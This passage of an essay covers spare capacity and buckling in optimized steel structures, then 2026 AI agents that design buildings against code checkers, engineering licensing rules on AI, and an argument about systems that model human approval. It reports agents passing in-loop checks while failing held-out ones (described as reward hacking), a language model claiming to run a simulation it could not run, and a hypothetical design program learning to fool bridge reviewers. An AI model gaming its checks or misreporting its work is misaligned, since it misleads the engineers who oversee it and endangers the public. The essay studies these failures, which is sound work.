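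Earlier researchers blamed the unused strength in steel frames on "rationalization", the practice of repeating a few beam sizes to make a building cheaper to order and put up. Dunant, Drewniok and colleagues doubted this after studying 27 more buildings in *Regularity and optimisation practice in steel structural frames in real design cases* (2018). They found no link between how regular a design was and how fully it used its steel, and fabricators told them that the discount for repeating sizes was small. The distribution of utilization peaked at about 80% and dropped sharply above that, which suggests that engineers stopped there on purpose. Software had already reduced the reserve. Average utilization was 76% where engineers had modeled the whole frame on a computer and 64% where they had not.

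Engineers' own explanations fit this better than rationalization does. For *Minimising energy in construction*, Orr, Drewniok and colleagues asked 129 practitioners for the main reason a part would be stronger than necessary. The most common answer, from 30%, was that the span, loading or layout might change before construction. Another 19% liked to have some spare capacity "just in case", and 17% were thinking of a later change of use. Only about a tenth were uncomfortable with a part that exactly met the requirement. Many also seem not to know how much spare capacity they leave, since 55% agreed that utilization in their designs was normally close to 100%.

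### What the spare capacity is worth

A beam with twice the strength the code requires is less likely to fail, although Moynihan and Allwood say the surplus steel does not enhance safety. In the earlier reliability index example, a beam at the code's limit had a strength of 1.9 times the average load and a β of 3.0. At half the utilization, the ratio is 3.8 and β is ln(3.8)/0.214, or 6.2, so the calculated chance of failure falls from 1 in 740 to less than one in a billion. The habit of stopping at 80% utilization, which no code mentions, raises β to 4.0 and lowers the calculated chance to about 1 in 38,000, roughly 50 times less than at the limit.

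The drop from 6.2 to 3.0 greatly overstates how much safety a whole building would lose if a program trimmed every beam to the limit, because the reserve is uneven. Roof beams, edge beams and beams that mainly tie columns together tend to have a lot of it, while a few heavily used beams have almost none and account for most of the risk. If nine beams are at half utilization and a tenth is at 100%, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 0.13%, nearly all of it from the tenth. Trimming the other nine to the limit raises that chance tenfold, to the 1.3% already calculated for ten such members, although each trimmed beam becomes millions of times more likely to fail.

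Many beams would also keep some spare strength after trimming, because limits on sagging and vibration would stop a program from reducing them to the minimum strength the code requires. Orr and colleagues report that these limits, rather than strength, determined the size of 63% of the beams in Dunant's study. The reliability index β also still leaves out human error, which would outweigh such a small calculated risk.

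The surveys weaken one argument for current codes. The American target of β = 3.0 came from calculations for beams that only just satisfied the older codes, but engineers justified it by their satisfaction with real buildings. If those buildings had roughly the spare capacity found in Britain, the engineers' good experience came mostly from beams with a much higher β. It therefore can't show that buildings full of beams at exactly 3.0 would perform as well.

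Design loads also contain a reserve. According to Orr and colleagues, surveys of real floors regularly find average loads of about 0.5 kilonewtons per square meter, whereas the typical respondent would design a city office for 3.0. An optimizer doesn't reduce this reserve, because the load is one of its inputs. But 46% of those who answered would reduce the loads in their design code if they could, and an optimizer would turn any reduction directly into thinner beams.

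### Two ways to buckle at once

Engineers can calculate how much strength a floor beam loses when it is trimmed, but the calculation can overestimate the strength of thin parts in compression. Such a part may buckle, or suddenly bow sideways, at a load far below what would crush it. Most structures can buckle in several shapes, called modes, each with its own critical load. In an aircraft panel made of thin skin and stiffening ribs, for example, the skin can ripple between the ribs or the whole panel can bow.

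Under compression, the skin of a ribbed panel can ripple between the ribs, or the whole panel can bow. If the skin would ripple first, the ribs are heavier than the calculation requires, so an optimizer trims them until both buckling modes have the same critical load. In 1974 the British engineers J. M. T. Thompson and G. W. Hunt warned that such a design can be dangerous, because two modes that are harmless separately may interact when their critical loads coincide. Small imperfections, such as a slight bow from manufacturing, can then take away much of the structure's strength.

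Augusti's model, which Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, cite as a classic example, shows how this happens. A rigid pole of length L stands on a hinge and carries a load P on top. One spring resists leaning north and another resists leaning east, both with stiffness k. The pole can buckle in either direction when P reaches k/L. If it leans only north, by an angle θ in radians, the load it can balance is approximately

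P = (k/L)(1 + θ²/6).

This load rises as the pole leans, so the pole has buckled but doesn't collapse. If it leans by θ in both directions, the load is approximately

P = (k/L)(1 − θ²/3).

When the pole leans in both directions at once, it can hold less the further it leans, so under a constant load it falls over. This is because the combined lean lowers the weight by more than the two separate leans added together, while the springs push back no harder than they would against those two leans.

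A real pole is never perfectly upright. If it already leans by a small angle θ₀ in both directions before anyone loads it, the most it can carry is approximately

P = (k/L)(1 − (1.5θ₀)^(2/3)).

An initial lean of 0.001, or one millimeter per meter of height in each direction, reduces the pole's strength by 1.3%, and a lean of 0.01 reduces it by 6%. The Dutch engineer W. T. Koiter showed in 1945 that many structures follow this pattern, with the loss of strength proportional to the two-thirds power of the imperfection's size. Small imperfections therefore reduce strength the most for their size, so making the pole ten times as straight would still leave more than a fifth of the loss.

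A second spring 50% stiffer than the first would largely prevent the interaction. The pole would still buckle northward at a load of k/L, but a perfectly made pole could lean more than 40 degrees before it also began to lean east. The extra stiffness doesn't raise the lowest buckling load, so an optimizer that calculates only that load would count it as wasted material.

Other structures can lose much more strength. Kouhia and colleagues consider a column sized to buckle and crush at the same load, which is where a simple optimizer would stop. In the simplest version of their model, an initial lean of 0.001 reduces the strength by about 14% if the column is ten times as long as it is wide, and by about 20% if it is twenty times as long. Shen and Wadee (2018) also note that permanent deformation of the metal makes thin-walled members with interacting buckling modes even more sensitive to imperfections.

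An optimized truss may have dozens of members that all buckle at the same load. In *Worst Shapes of Imperfections for Space Trusses with Many Simultaneously Buckling Members*, Peek and Triantafyllidis show how to calculate which pattern of small bends would weaken such a truss the most. They mention a lattice dome in Bucharest that failed at an estimated 40% of the theoretical load for a perfect dome.

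The danger is real, but some early studies exaggerated it. Byskov (2004) explains in *Mode Interaction in Structures* that the first analyses of truss columns ignored that the long members continue from one bay to the next, which made the interaction between buckling modes look worse than it was. Reis and Roorda (1979) describe in *Post-Buckling Behavior under Mode Interaction* cases where designing for simultaneous buckling does not increase sensitivity to imperfections, and support one of them with experiments.

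Byskov adds that the simple optimum may still be the best design after imperfections have weakened it. If optimization makes a panel 20% stronger for its weight and imperfections then reduce its strength by 10%, the panel is still 8% stronger than before. But if a designer or a program uses the whole 20% to make the panel lighter, no extra strength is left to offset the imperfections.

### Tests on optimized panels

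Hunt later helped test optimized panels at the University of Bath. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues (2001) compressed five aluminum panels of three shapes until they collapsed. The panels had been designed by a fast program based on linear buckling theory. Every panel failed with significant interaction between buckling modes. One form of failure, which combined bowing of the whole panel with buckling of the stiffeners, was "violently unstable and unpredictable" and could happen even when the first ripples in the skin were pushing the panel the other way. Five panels can't show how common such failures are, but the results are what Thompson and Hunt would have expected.

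In a follow-up, *Optimum Design and Testing of a Post-Buckled Stiffened Panel*, Lillico, Butler and colleagues set the program to allow for an initial bow of 1/500 of the panel's length, about a millimeter, in either direction. They let the skin buckle at 60% of the design load and assumed it would then keep half its stiffness. The four panels they built to the resulting design failed under test at between 71.6 and 77.0 kilonewtons, 4% to 12% above the design load of 69 kilonewtons.

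Including the imperfection worked, though with some luck. Two of the four panels failed through a local buckle at a free edge, which neither the design program nor a more detailed simulation had predicted. The detailed simulation had also predicted a strength of only 65.4 kilonewtons for a panel bowed in the worse direction. The team conceded that the good agreement might look "somewhat coincidental", because the design program's strict test for failure seemed to offset a bending effect that the program left out.

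The engineers had given the program constraints that it couldn't satisfy all at once. It produced different designs from different starting points, some of which could carry much less than the design load, and the engineers used their judgment to choose among them. They also hadn't included a requirement that the panels fail gently. After reaching its maximum load, one panel lost 14% of that load and another lost 68%.

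### Giving the optimizer a better problem

The Bath follow-up is an example of the standard reply to Thompson and Hunt, which is that designers should include the danger in the optimization. Kouhia and colleagues did this by minimizing a column's cost and its sensitivity to imperfections together. The result was a thicker column made of the weakest steel allowed, which an experienced engineer might well have chosen too.

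Designers can account for damage in the same way, by requiring a structure to survive the loss of any one member, as British guidance does for columns. Suppose three rods share a load equally. If one breaks, each of the others must carry half the load instead of a third, so all three need to be 50% stronger. Ten rods would each need only 11% more strength, so a program that minimizes steel will tend toward many thin rods. This protects well against an accident that breaks one rod, but much less well against corrosion, which attacks all ten and removes a larger share of a thin rod than of a thick one.

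A more general method is to limit the probability of failure. *Reliability-Based Topology Optimization Using Large Deviation Theory* (Maghazeh, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) applies this to topology optimization, in which a program calculates where to keep material in a solid shape divided into thousands of small elements. One example is an L-shaped steel beam under an uncertain load. The comparison design, optimized for average performance over random loads, filled 26% of the available space and had a failure probability of 0.0158. With a limit on that probability, the program added bars near the inner corner, where stress concentrates. The new design used about 8% more material, filling 28% of the space, and its failure probability was 0.0012, about 13 times lower.

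Making a structure more reliable sometimes takes much more material. In another example, a simple beam, reducing the failure probability from 0.16 to 0.009 took about twice as much. Two of the three designs narrowly missed their target failure probabilities, including the L-shaped beam, whose target was 0.001.

On the simple beam, the researchers also tried an older method that approximates the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions with a straight line. The target was a 1% chance of failure, but when they tested the finished design in 10,000 random cases, they found a 4% chance. The optimizer had met its target only according to the approximation. Any engineer who uses such a program could run a held-out check like this one, which tests the design against something the optimizer never had as a target.

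The check used the same assumed probabilities as the optimizer, so it could reveal errors in the optimizer's arithmetic but not in those assumptions. For the L-shaped beam, the researchers let the load and the steel's stiffness vary, but in a model like theirs, stiffness doesn't affect the stresses under a given load. They fixed the yield strength at exactly 370 megapascals. If it varied by 10%, as American engineers assumed for steel in 1980, the failure probability would rise from 0.0012 to roughly 0.004. Their model also doesn't check whether the thin bars would buckle, so a program could meet the reliability target exactly and still produce the coincident modes that Thompson and Hunt warned about.

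A target probability of failure doesn't account for how severe a failure would be. As Chaudhuri, Kramer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization*, it treats a load 0.01 kilonewtons above a structure's strength the same as one 100 kilonewtons above it. Two designs that fail in 1% of cases can look equally safe even if one would barely fail and the other would collapse. Chaudhuri and colleagues prefer to limit the average result in the worst cases, for example the worst 1%. The first design would then need a small change and the second a large one. This is better for hazards whose severity matters, but somebody still has to decide how many cases count as the worst and where failure begins. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that setting the failure threshold involves expert knowledge.

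For hazards that people have listed and measured, these methods can repair most of the damage that optimization does, and they can put material where it reduces the risk most. But people have to decide which hazards to list. An engineer who leaves spare capacity "just in case" has no probability distribution for the case in mind, and so has nothing to enter into the program. If the engineer leaves the case out, the optimizer will treat the spare capacity as waste.

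A crude way to keep some of that protection is to cap the program at 80% utilization. For a part with a safety factor of 1.5, the cap raises the factor to 1.5/0.8, or 1.875, which the US Air Force used for aircraft that would never be tested to ultimate load. The cap would cover the 14% that the stockier column lost to a slight lean. Where strength governs the design, it could require up to 25% more steel than designing to the limit.

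Moynihan and Allwood want standards to encourage higher utilization instead, by setting a minimum or making designers justify anything below a target range. The two ideas are compatible. A code that specified utilization between 70% and 80% would save much of the steel that British buildings now waste, and would replace a margin that depends on engineers' habits with one chosen deliberately.

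## AI agents that design buildings against code checks

The optimization programs in the last section worked on problems that an engineer had already set up by defining the supports, loads and constraints. In 2026 several research groups published systems that set up the problem themselves from a written request, such as one for a concrete office tower on a given site. In each system, a language model reads the request and proposes a design. Language models are unreliable at arithmetic, so conventional software does the structural calculations.

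### From checking to repairing

Programs that check buildings against codes are older than language models. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces them to rule-based checking research that Charles Eastman's group published in 2009. People originally had to translate each clause into a rule by hand. Language models can now draft the rules from the code's text, which makes a checker much easier to build. But most checkers still only list violations, which an engineer has to fix.

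In the newer systems, the language model proposes dimensions, a solver computes the forces and movements in the structure, and a checker compares them with the code's limits. If the checker finds violations, the system sends the list back to the model, which revises the design to remove them. The loop ends when the checker finds no violations or the system runs out of attempts.

In Luo and colleagues' system, the message to the model gives the size of each violation and the direction of the repair. If a beam sags 21% more than the limit, for example, the model should deepen it or use a better grade of material, and must not make it smaller. Suppose the beam spans 10 meters and may sag by 1/250 of its span, or 40 millimeters, but the solver predicts 48.4 millimeters. The stiffness of a rectangular beam grows with the cube of its depth, so making the beam about 7% deeper is enough.

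### Forty-four small structures

Luo and colleagues tested their system on 44 cases: simple beams, cantilevers, beams over several supports, trusses, and frames of two to four stories. When a language model produced each design in one attempt, 56.8% complied. Giving the model engineering tools or dividing the work among five agents made no difference. With the loop on, 98.6% of 440 runs ended in a compliant design. The other six were all frames with a poor layout, which the system couldn't repair because it could change only the sizes of members. It marked those designs as failed and left them to the engineer.

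The checker limited sagging to 1/250 of the span for simple beams and trusses, 1/200 for cantilevers, and 1/300 for frames and beams over several supports. It also compared the greatest stress with the material's design strength and limited the slenderness of compressed truss members. It made a few other checks, but the system analyzed only two-dimensional, elastic structures. A compliance rate of 98.6% therefore does not measure how well the designs would withstand fatigue, fire or the loss of a member.

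The loop also cut material use by about 5.8%, and the average of the designs' lowest safety factors fell from 10.4 to 6.7. Luo and colleagues think that the one-attempt designs complied by being oversized and that the loop trimmed the excess, which is the loss of unused capacity described in the last section. The trimming was partly a result of how the system scores designs. Once a design complies, the system grades it on safety, economy, efficiency and sustainability, and the economy grade is highest within a preferred band of utilization. An average factor of 6.7 is still very high for such simple structures, but some designs could be close to their limits.

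Two smaller tests suggest that the designs complied because the model worked from the checker's numbers. Replacing the language model with a different one made no detectable difference on five of the cases, and removing the part of the system that looks up and cites clauses from the code hardly changed the designs on nine cases. The code's wording mainly helped people trace a violation to its source. If the compliance came from the checker's numbers, a better model would not make up for a hazard missing from the checker.

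### A benchmark of whole buildings

*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to whole buildings. The title comes from "vibe coding", the programmer Andrej Karpathy's term for accepting whatever code a model writes as long as it runs. The researchers wanted to know what happens when a model designs a building this way and the test is whether the building stands.

The benchmark contains 3,577 buildings, some invented and some modeled on real ones, under codes from China, Europe, the United States, Japan, India and New Zealand. The agent receives a written brief, a sketch with text, or photographs. Before testing any agents, the researchers sorted 3,216 of the buildings with an exhaustive search program, without a language model. Resizing the members was enough for 1,836, and 345 needed another shear wall or core (the stiff concrete shaft around the elevators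 and stairs). The program couldn't solve the remaining 1,035. The main results come from 130 of the 345, because nearly every agent passes the easy buildings and none passes the hardest.

For each limit, the checker computes a margin:

ρ = s × (limit − q) / |limit|

Here q is the calculated quantity, and s is +1 if the limit is a maximum and −1 if it is a minimum. Suppose a story may sway by at most 1/500 of its height and the solver predicts 1/625. The sway margin is (0.0020 − 0.0016)/0.0020, or 0.20, which is a utilization of 80%. If each story must also have at least 70% of the stiffness of the one above, and one has 63%, its stiffness margin is −(0.70 − 0.63)/0.70, or −0.10. A building's result is its worst margin, so this one fails. If the checker used the average of the two margins, 0.05, the building would pass.

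The researchers' own agent, PE-Loop, splits the design work between a language model and an ordinary search routine. The language model chooses the general layout, such as whether to start with a core or shear walls. The search routine then looks for the smallest square column that passes, from 0.30 to 2.50 meters wide in steps of 50 millimeters. It tries the largest size first and, if that passes, keeps halving the range, so it needs at most eight solver runs to choose among 45 sizes. If even the largest column fails, the language model picks one change, such as adding a core or a wall, and the search starts again. If the agent has no passing design after up to three such changes and about 15 solver runs, it reports failure.

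### Passing the loop and failing the rest

Jiang and colleagues then put each finished design through three held-out checks.

The first held-out check simulated an earthquake. During the search, the solver had represented earthquakes by equivalent steady forces. For the check, the researchers chose from 44 recordings of 22 real earthquakes the one that best matched the shaking the code assumes at the site, and scaled it to the same strength. They then calculated the building's movement through time and compared its greatest sway with the limit used in the loop. The second check did much the same with three ten-minute records of gusting wind. For buildings over 150 meters, it also limited the acceleration of the top floor.

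The third was a rule from the Chinese seismic code that a beam's clear span, measured between the faces of its columns, must be at least four times its depth. Short, deep beams tend to crack diagonally and fail suddenly in an earthquake instead of bending.

The table shows the results for three attempts at each of the 130 buildings with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of four language models in the study. The last column is for a later version of the agent.

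| Check | PE-Loop | PE-Loop with the beam rule in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| All checks in the loop | 91.28% | 61.54% |
| Held-out earthquake | 60.77% | 51.79% |
| Held-out wind | 70.00% | 53.59% |
| Beam proportions | 46.41% | 61.54% |
| Everything | 35.64% | 45.38% |

Of the original agent's 390 designs, 356 passed the checks in the loop, but only 139 passed every check. So 61% of the designs that appeared to comply failed at least one check that the agent had not been designing to.

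The beam rule caused the most failures. In the benchmark's simplified model, beams are normally 0.8 times as deep as the columns are wide, so a thicker column both deepens the beams and shortens their clear span. With column centers 6 meters apart, widening the columns from 1 meter to 1.45 meters shortens the clear span from 5 meters to 4.55 and deepens the beams from 0.8 meters to 1.16. The ratio of span to depth falls from 6.25 to 3.9, which breaks the rule.

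PE-Loop often ended up with such columns because the researchers had it try every column size before it considered another core or wall. If enormous columns were enough to pass, the building got them, even when a wall would have been better. The search routine ran without the language model, and the beam rule was not among its checks, so nothing in the process intended to cheat. The result is still reward hacking in the sense used in the first section, which doesn't require intent. Retraining a language model on the checker's results could teach it to exploit the rules, but neither PE-Loop nor the system that Luo and colleagues built does this.

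The order of changes explains only part of the problem. Four general-purpose agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, used the same language model and solver as PE-Loop but chose what to change first. Between 35% and 38% of their passing designs broke the beam rule, compared with 49% for PE-Loop. Claude Code did best of the four, with 31% of its designs passing everything. PE-Loop's lead over Claude Code is small enough to be due to chance.

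### Moving the rule into the loop

A simple repair now caps beam depth at a quarter of the clear span before each solver run and excludes columns so thick that no permitted beam would comply. The share of designs that passed in the loop fell from 91.28% to 61.54%, because many of the earlier designs had passed only by breaking the rule. The share that passed everything rose from 35.64% to 45.38%, so anyone comparing the two versions by their compliance in the loop would have picked the worse one. The repaired agent also used about 10% less concrete on average, although this may be partly because the two versions succeeded on different buildings.

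The repaired agent satisfies the beam rule every time its design passes the loop, but only because the rule has become one of its constraints. Its perfect record isn't evidence that it follows the many rules it hasn't been given. Jiang and colleagues compiled 86 codes into a database of 625 linked entries, but the beam rule is the only rule on member proportions that they turned into a check. They left out a minimum column size because the six groups of codes don't all define it the same way, and a limit on column compression because their software doesn't report the forces in individual members.

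The earthquake failures, which affected a third of the original agent's passing designs, probably have a different cause. The agent's search stops at the smallest column that passes, so the building is likely to be close to its sway limit. A recorded earthquake that shakes it slightly harder than the code's smoothed version would push it past that limit. The check also used only one recording, while codes usually call for several, so some designs may have passed or failed by chance.

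A comparison on another 59 buildings also suggests that saving material weakened the designs. A search program without a language model found compliant designs as often as PE-Loop, whose designs used 5.66% more concrete. But only 19% to 31% of the search program's designs passed the held-out wind check, depending on the type of search, compared with 72% of PE-Loop's. Jiang and colleagues credit the language model's choices of layout, but the extra concrete may also have helped, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

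### A language model as the judge

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues used a language model instead of the physics engine to judge whether designs complied. They gave it the brief, the code's limits and the design's dimensions, but not the solver's results. On 60 of the harder buildings, with three attempts at each, the model accepted 89 of 180 designs. According to the solver, 52 of those 89 (58.43%) did not comply. With a stronger language model, the share was similar, at 56.94%. When the physics engine was the judge, 140 of 180 designs complied.

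This is good evidence against letting a language model approve a structure by reading its dimensions, but weaker evidence about language models as judges in general, because this one had to guess how far a building would sway, which an experienced engineer couldn't do accurately either. A judge that could read the solver's output might do much better. The physics engine's false-acceptance rate was zero by definition, because the researchers used the same engine to decide which acceptances were false.

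The same circularity limits the held-out checks. They apply new loads to the same simplified model of the building, so they can't reveal errors in it. The model is elastic, the shaking comes from one direction, and for most of the buildings the researchers estimated the shape of the floor plan from its area. Jiang and colleagues also published pictures of six models made by the same software. One, based on the town hall in Hilversum in the Netherlands, consists of four separate pieces that move independently in an earthquake.

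The most important omission is strength. Jiang and colleagues write that the loop ends only when every strength constraint holds, but the checks they list mostly concern the stiffness of the whole building: how far it sways, how much it twists, and whether one story is much softer than the next. None of them compares the strength of a beam or column with its load, so a building could pass every check in the table with a column that is too weak. The solver also applies no load factors. That is normal for checking sway, but it means the factors of 1.2 and 1.6, and the reliability index behind them, do not affect these designs.

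Jiang and colleagues state that the designs are schematic and that no licensed engineer has reviewed them. They also caution that passing the benchmark shows compliance with certain clauses, not that a building is safe.

### Automating the steps around the design

A checker can only test the model it receives, so if an agent misreads the request, the solver may correctly analyze the wrong building. Jiang and colleagues excluded this problem by judging every design against the true shape of the building, even when the agent worked from a photograph.

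*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a request through building a model, validating it, running the solver, checking the results where it can, and writing a report. The system records each step. The benchmark has 150 tasks, and an attempt succeeds only if every required step is right. On standard tasks, the structural model must match a reference model part by part, and the solver's results must match too.

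On those tasks, agents with only general instructions produced a structural model 87.0% of the time, but 25.0% of the attempts matched the reference and 22.0% succeeded overall. With the system's specialized instructions for frames, trusses and other types of structure, 82.9% succeeded. The agents did worse when they had to read images or drawings, recognizing the type of structure in 79.8% of attempts but reconstructing it correctly in 53.5%. Even when an agent correctly identifies a truss, a reviewer should therefore still check its dimensions, supports and loads.

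Other agents estimate the risk itself. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a plain-language problem into a reliability index and a probability of failure. Language models identify the uncertain quantities, choose a method and write the code. A conventional solver then computes the results, and the user confirms the main choices. On 20 test problems, the typical error in the probability of failure was 3.8%, compared with 76.6% when the same language model answered directly, without the solver. One direct answer included a description of running a simulation, although the model had no way to run one.

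A calculation can finish normally and still give a misleading result. In the largest reliability index error, the system reported an index of 3.03 for a bridge girder, while the reference value was 2.00. The girder would seem to meet the American target of 3.0, but its chance of failure was 2.3% rather than 0.12%. The system had used the same kind of straight-line approximation that misled an optimizer in the last section. It offers a more accurate follow-up calculation, but the user has to know that it's needed.

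The system can calculate the right number and still misinterpret it. In the worked example, which checked a slender steel column for buckling, it calculated an index of 2.66. It correctly reported that this was below the European target of 3.8, but added that it might be acceptable for serviceability checks, which concern problems such as sagging. That lower standard didn't apply, because a column that buckles can no longer carry its load.

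### Who answers for the design

In most places, a licensed engineer must approve a building's design, and professional bodies agree that using AI doesn't change who is responsible. ASCE (2024) stated in a policy that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgment. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors decided in 2024 that its existing rules were adequate. Since then, other bodies have described in more detail what engineers who use AI must do.

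American licensing rules depend on "responsible charge", which means direct control and personal supervision of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds in its position statement *Responsible Charge* that the engineer must be actively involved from conception to completion. NSPE's ethics board applied this standard to AI in the case *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025). An environmental engineer used unfamiliar AI drafting software to prepare plans for groundwater infrastructure, gave them a cursory review and delivered them under seal. The client found that dimensions were misaligned and that safety features required by local regulations were missing. The board did not object to the software itself, but found that the engineer acted unethically by sealing the plans without having been in responsible charge of them. It compared directing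 an AI tool to directing an intern, whose proposals an engineer should question and understand before accepting.

State and national bodies have added their own conditions. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from North Carolina's licensing board (2025), requires the engineer to be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. In 2025, NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, adopted a position statement calling for independent checks and clear records of methods, data and assumptions. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) passed the statement on to licensees, but Idaho has not made it a law or rule. In Europe, Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) advises engineers to treat AI output as "preliminary inputs requiring verification" and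 describes sign-off as a personal responsibility that they cannot delegate to a tool.

The most detailed of these documents is PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. It tells engineers to test a tool on problems with known answers, find out where it fails, and verify its designs independently by traditional methods or professional judgment. They must record the tool's version and role. They must also tell clients when AI has materially influenced the work, although NSPE's ethics board found no general duty to do so. An engineer in the province can't use the software as a defense in a disciplinary case.

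These rules fit the design loops awkwardly, because an agent like PE-Loop delivers a finished design, and an engineer who only reviews finished drawings is not in responsible charge. The engineer could take part by choosing the layout, setting the constraints and approving the main changes as the agent makes them. Some of the systems allow for this. Luo and colleagues' system, for example, shows the user a picture of the structure, with its supports and loads, and waits for confirmation before calculating anything.

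Speed makes this kind of involvement harder. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PE-Loop produced about 34 passing designs an hour. If an engineer needed two hours to review each one, an hour of computing would create 68 hours of review. Firms will be tempted to shorten the review, for example by having the engineer only confirm that the checks passed. An engineer reviewing PE-Loop's original designs this way would have approved all 356 that passed the loop, including the 217 that failed another check.

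The guidance mostly covers who is responsible, with less detail on which checks to run. An "independent" check should do more than repeat the agent's own checks, because the same solver will give the same answer. The engineer needs to apply rules that the agent didn't have and, ideally, use a different model of the structure. Luo and colleagues made this second kind of comparison for their solver, checking it against textbook formulas and another company's software on ten standard cases. But this tested only the solver, which can be correct even when the design it analyzes is bad.

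An engineer also cannot easily tell which rules the agent lacked. PEGNL warns that engineering software often contains its developers' assumptions and judgments, which users may not be able to identify by using the program or reading a description of it. PE-Loop contained at least two of these. Its developers tied beam depth to column width and had it try thicker columns before adding walls. Both choices strongly affected the designs but would not appear in a list of passed checks.

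For this reason, holding only the user responsible may not be enough. NSPE holds that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. That would cover whoever decides which clauses go into the checker, since that decision can affect thousands of buildings, while an ordinary engineer's affects one. This is only a position so far, and *AI and the Licensed Engineer*, NSPE's notice for an October 2026 event, says a working group was still examining engineers' obligations when they use AI agents.

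## Whether written rules can replace a model of human judgment

An engineer who reviews an AI agent's building can judge only how good it looks. The gap between how good it looks and how good it is may depend on what the agent has learned about engineers. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made this point about AI in general in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They wanted safety researchers to put more effort into systems without a "human model", a representation of what people want, approve of or will do. A design code might make such a system possible, because its writers have already turned their judgment into rules about steel and concrete.

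### The case against modeling people

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want after careful reflection from the procedures used to find out, such as asking someone to approve a design. A model of human judgment captures only the procedure. A program may predict very accurately whether people will approve a plan without predicting whether they would want it after careful reflection.

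Their example is a highly capable AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its developers aren't sure it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data for an invented city, and then on stranger data. Each time it produces a sensible-looking network and supports it with figures and arguments. The developers then have to decide whether to use the system for the real city.

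Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the network more if the system that designed it had no human model. The developers can assess the design only with their own judgment, and a system that has learned what they approve of may have designed the network to win their approval, even if that made it worse for passengers. If the system had no human model, the developers' review would be closer to what the essay calls an independent audit.

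Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has about a 90% chance of being good. Half of a second system's designs are also good, but it has learned what reviewers look for, so they approve 60% of its bad designs. An approved design from this system has only a 61% chance of being good, although the reviewers are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

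Leaving out the human model doesn't remove the problem entirely. If developers reject a flawed design, adjust the system and try again, they gradually select for flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection weaker because it happens only when people review a design, whereas a system with a human model can select for such flaws throughout its search.

A model of human judgment can also make the effects of a programming error worse. A bug once reversed the sign of the reward while OpenAI was training a language model on people's ratings. OpenAI had instructed raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text. The same bug in a program that designs lightweight beams would only make it use as much steel as possible.

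### What a system without a human model would lack

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that their proposal has serious difficulties. Somebody has to specify what a good transit network is, and written objectives usually leave out things that people care about. Almost any task also contains information about people. The specification for a transit network has to describe its passengers to some extent, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever composed it. Systems that model people may also do better work than systems that don't.

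Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, thought these difficulties were close to decisive. Each yes-or-no fact about what people want halves the range of things a system might do, so 20 such facts narrow a million possibilities to about one. A useful system needs a great many of these facts, and a system that has them understands people well, even if its developers didn't intend it to. Developers could build a less useful system, but somebody else would probably build the useful one. Shah therefore preferred to work on overseeing systems that model people.

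Oversight also gives a system information about people. In a 2021 debate, Shah and Garrabrant agreed that reviewers reveal more about themselves if they comment on how a system reached its answer as well as on whether the answer works. Shah guessed that such comments might increase the information about people tenfold for a physics problem, though he admitted making up the number. The comments would hardly matter for sales or marketing, because those tasks are already about people.

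Garrabrant accepted that a system trained without such comments might reason in ways nobody understands. But he thought it would be easier to verify that a system isn't thinking about people at all than that it is thinking about them for acceptable reasons. Shah doubted this approach would succeed, though he favored steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

Shah was probably right about AI in general, since today's most capable systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Structural design supports Garrabrant's position better, because ordinary search software can size the members without any information about reviewers, as it did in PE-Loop.

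### A footbridge designed to a code

A code can supply many of the facts that Shah had in mind, already expressed in millimeters and kilonewtons, but it reveals very little about how to persuade anyone. For example, the American factor of 1.2 on permanent load partly reflects what engineers of 1980 would accept, but a program can't learn from it how to persuade an engineer to approve a weak beam. Engineers can also read a code's clauses and argue about them, which is much harder to do with what a neural network has learned about people.

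Suppose a city wants a footbridge with steel beams and a concrete deck to span 30 meters over the tracks at a station. A program searches for the cheapest design that passes a checker, which tests strength and limits sag to 1/250 of the span, or 120 millimeters. The design it selects sags 80 millimeters under its own weight and another 40 under a crowd, so it only just complies.

The checker has no test for vibration. A simple beam naturally bounces about 18/√d times a second, where d is its sag in millimeters under its own weight. For this bridge the rate is about 2.0, and people take roughly two steps a second, so every step would add to the bounce.

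A reviewer will learn nothing about the bounce by running the same checker again, but one who thinks of vibration can find the fault in a minute with the formula. The program has no information about reviewers, so it has done nothing to hide the fault from them. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this advantage, but it exists only if the reviewer has a test that wasn't part of the objective.

Now suppose the city uses a program trained on thousands of earlier submissions and the reviewers' decisions on them. It may have learned that reviewers reject bouncy bridges, which would fill the gap in the checker, since no rule mentions them. But it may also have learned that reviewers ask about vibration mainly when a bridge looks slender. A designer could then improve the chance of approval either by stiffening the bridge or by adding a tall parapet that makes a thin deck look solid. Raising the natural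 rate to 3 bounces a second would take about 2.3 times the stiffness, whereas the parapet costs little, so a design program that minimizes cost would tend to choose the parapet.

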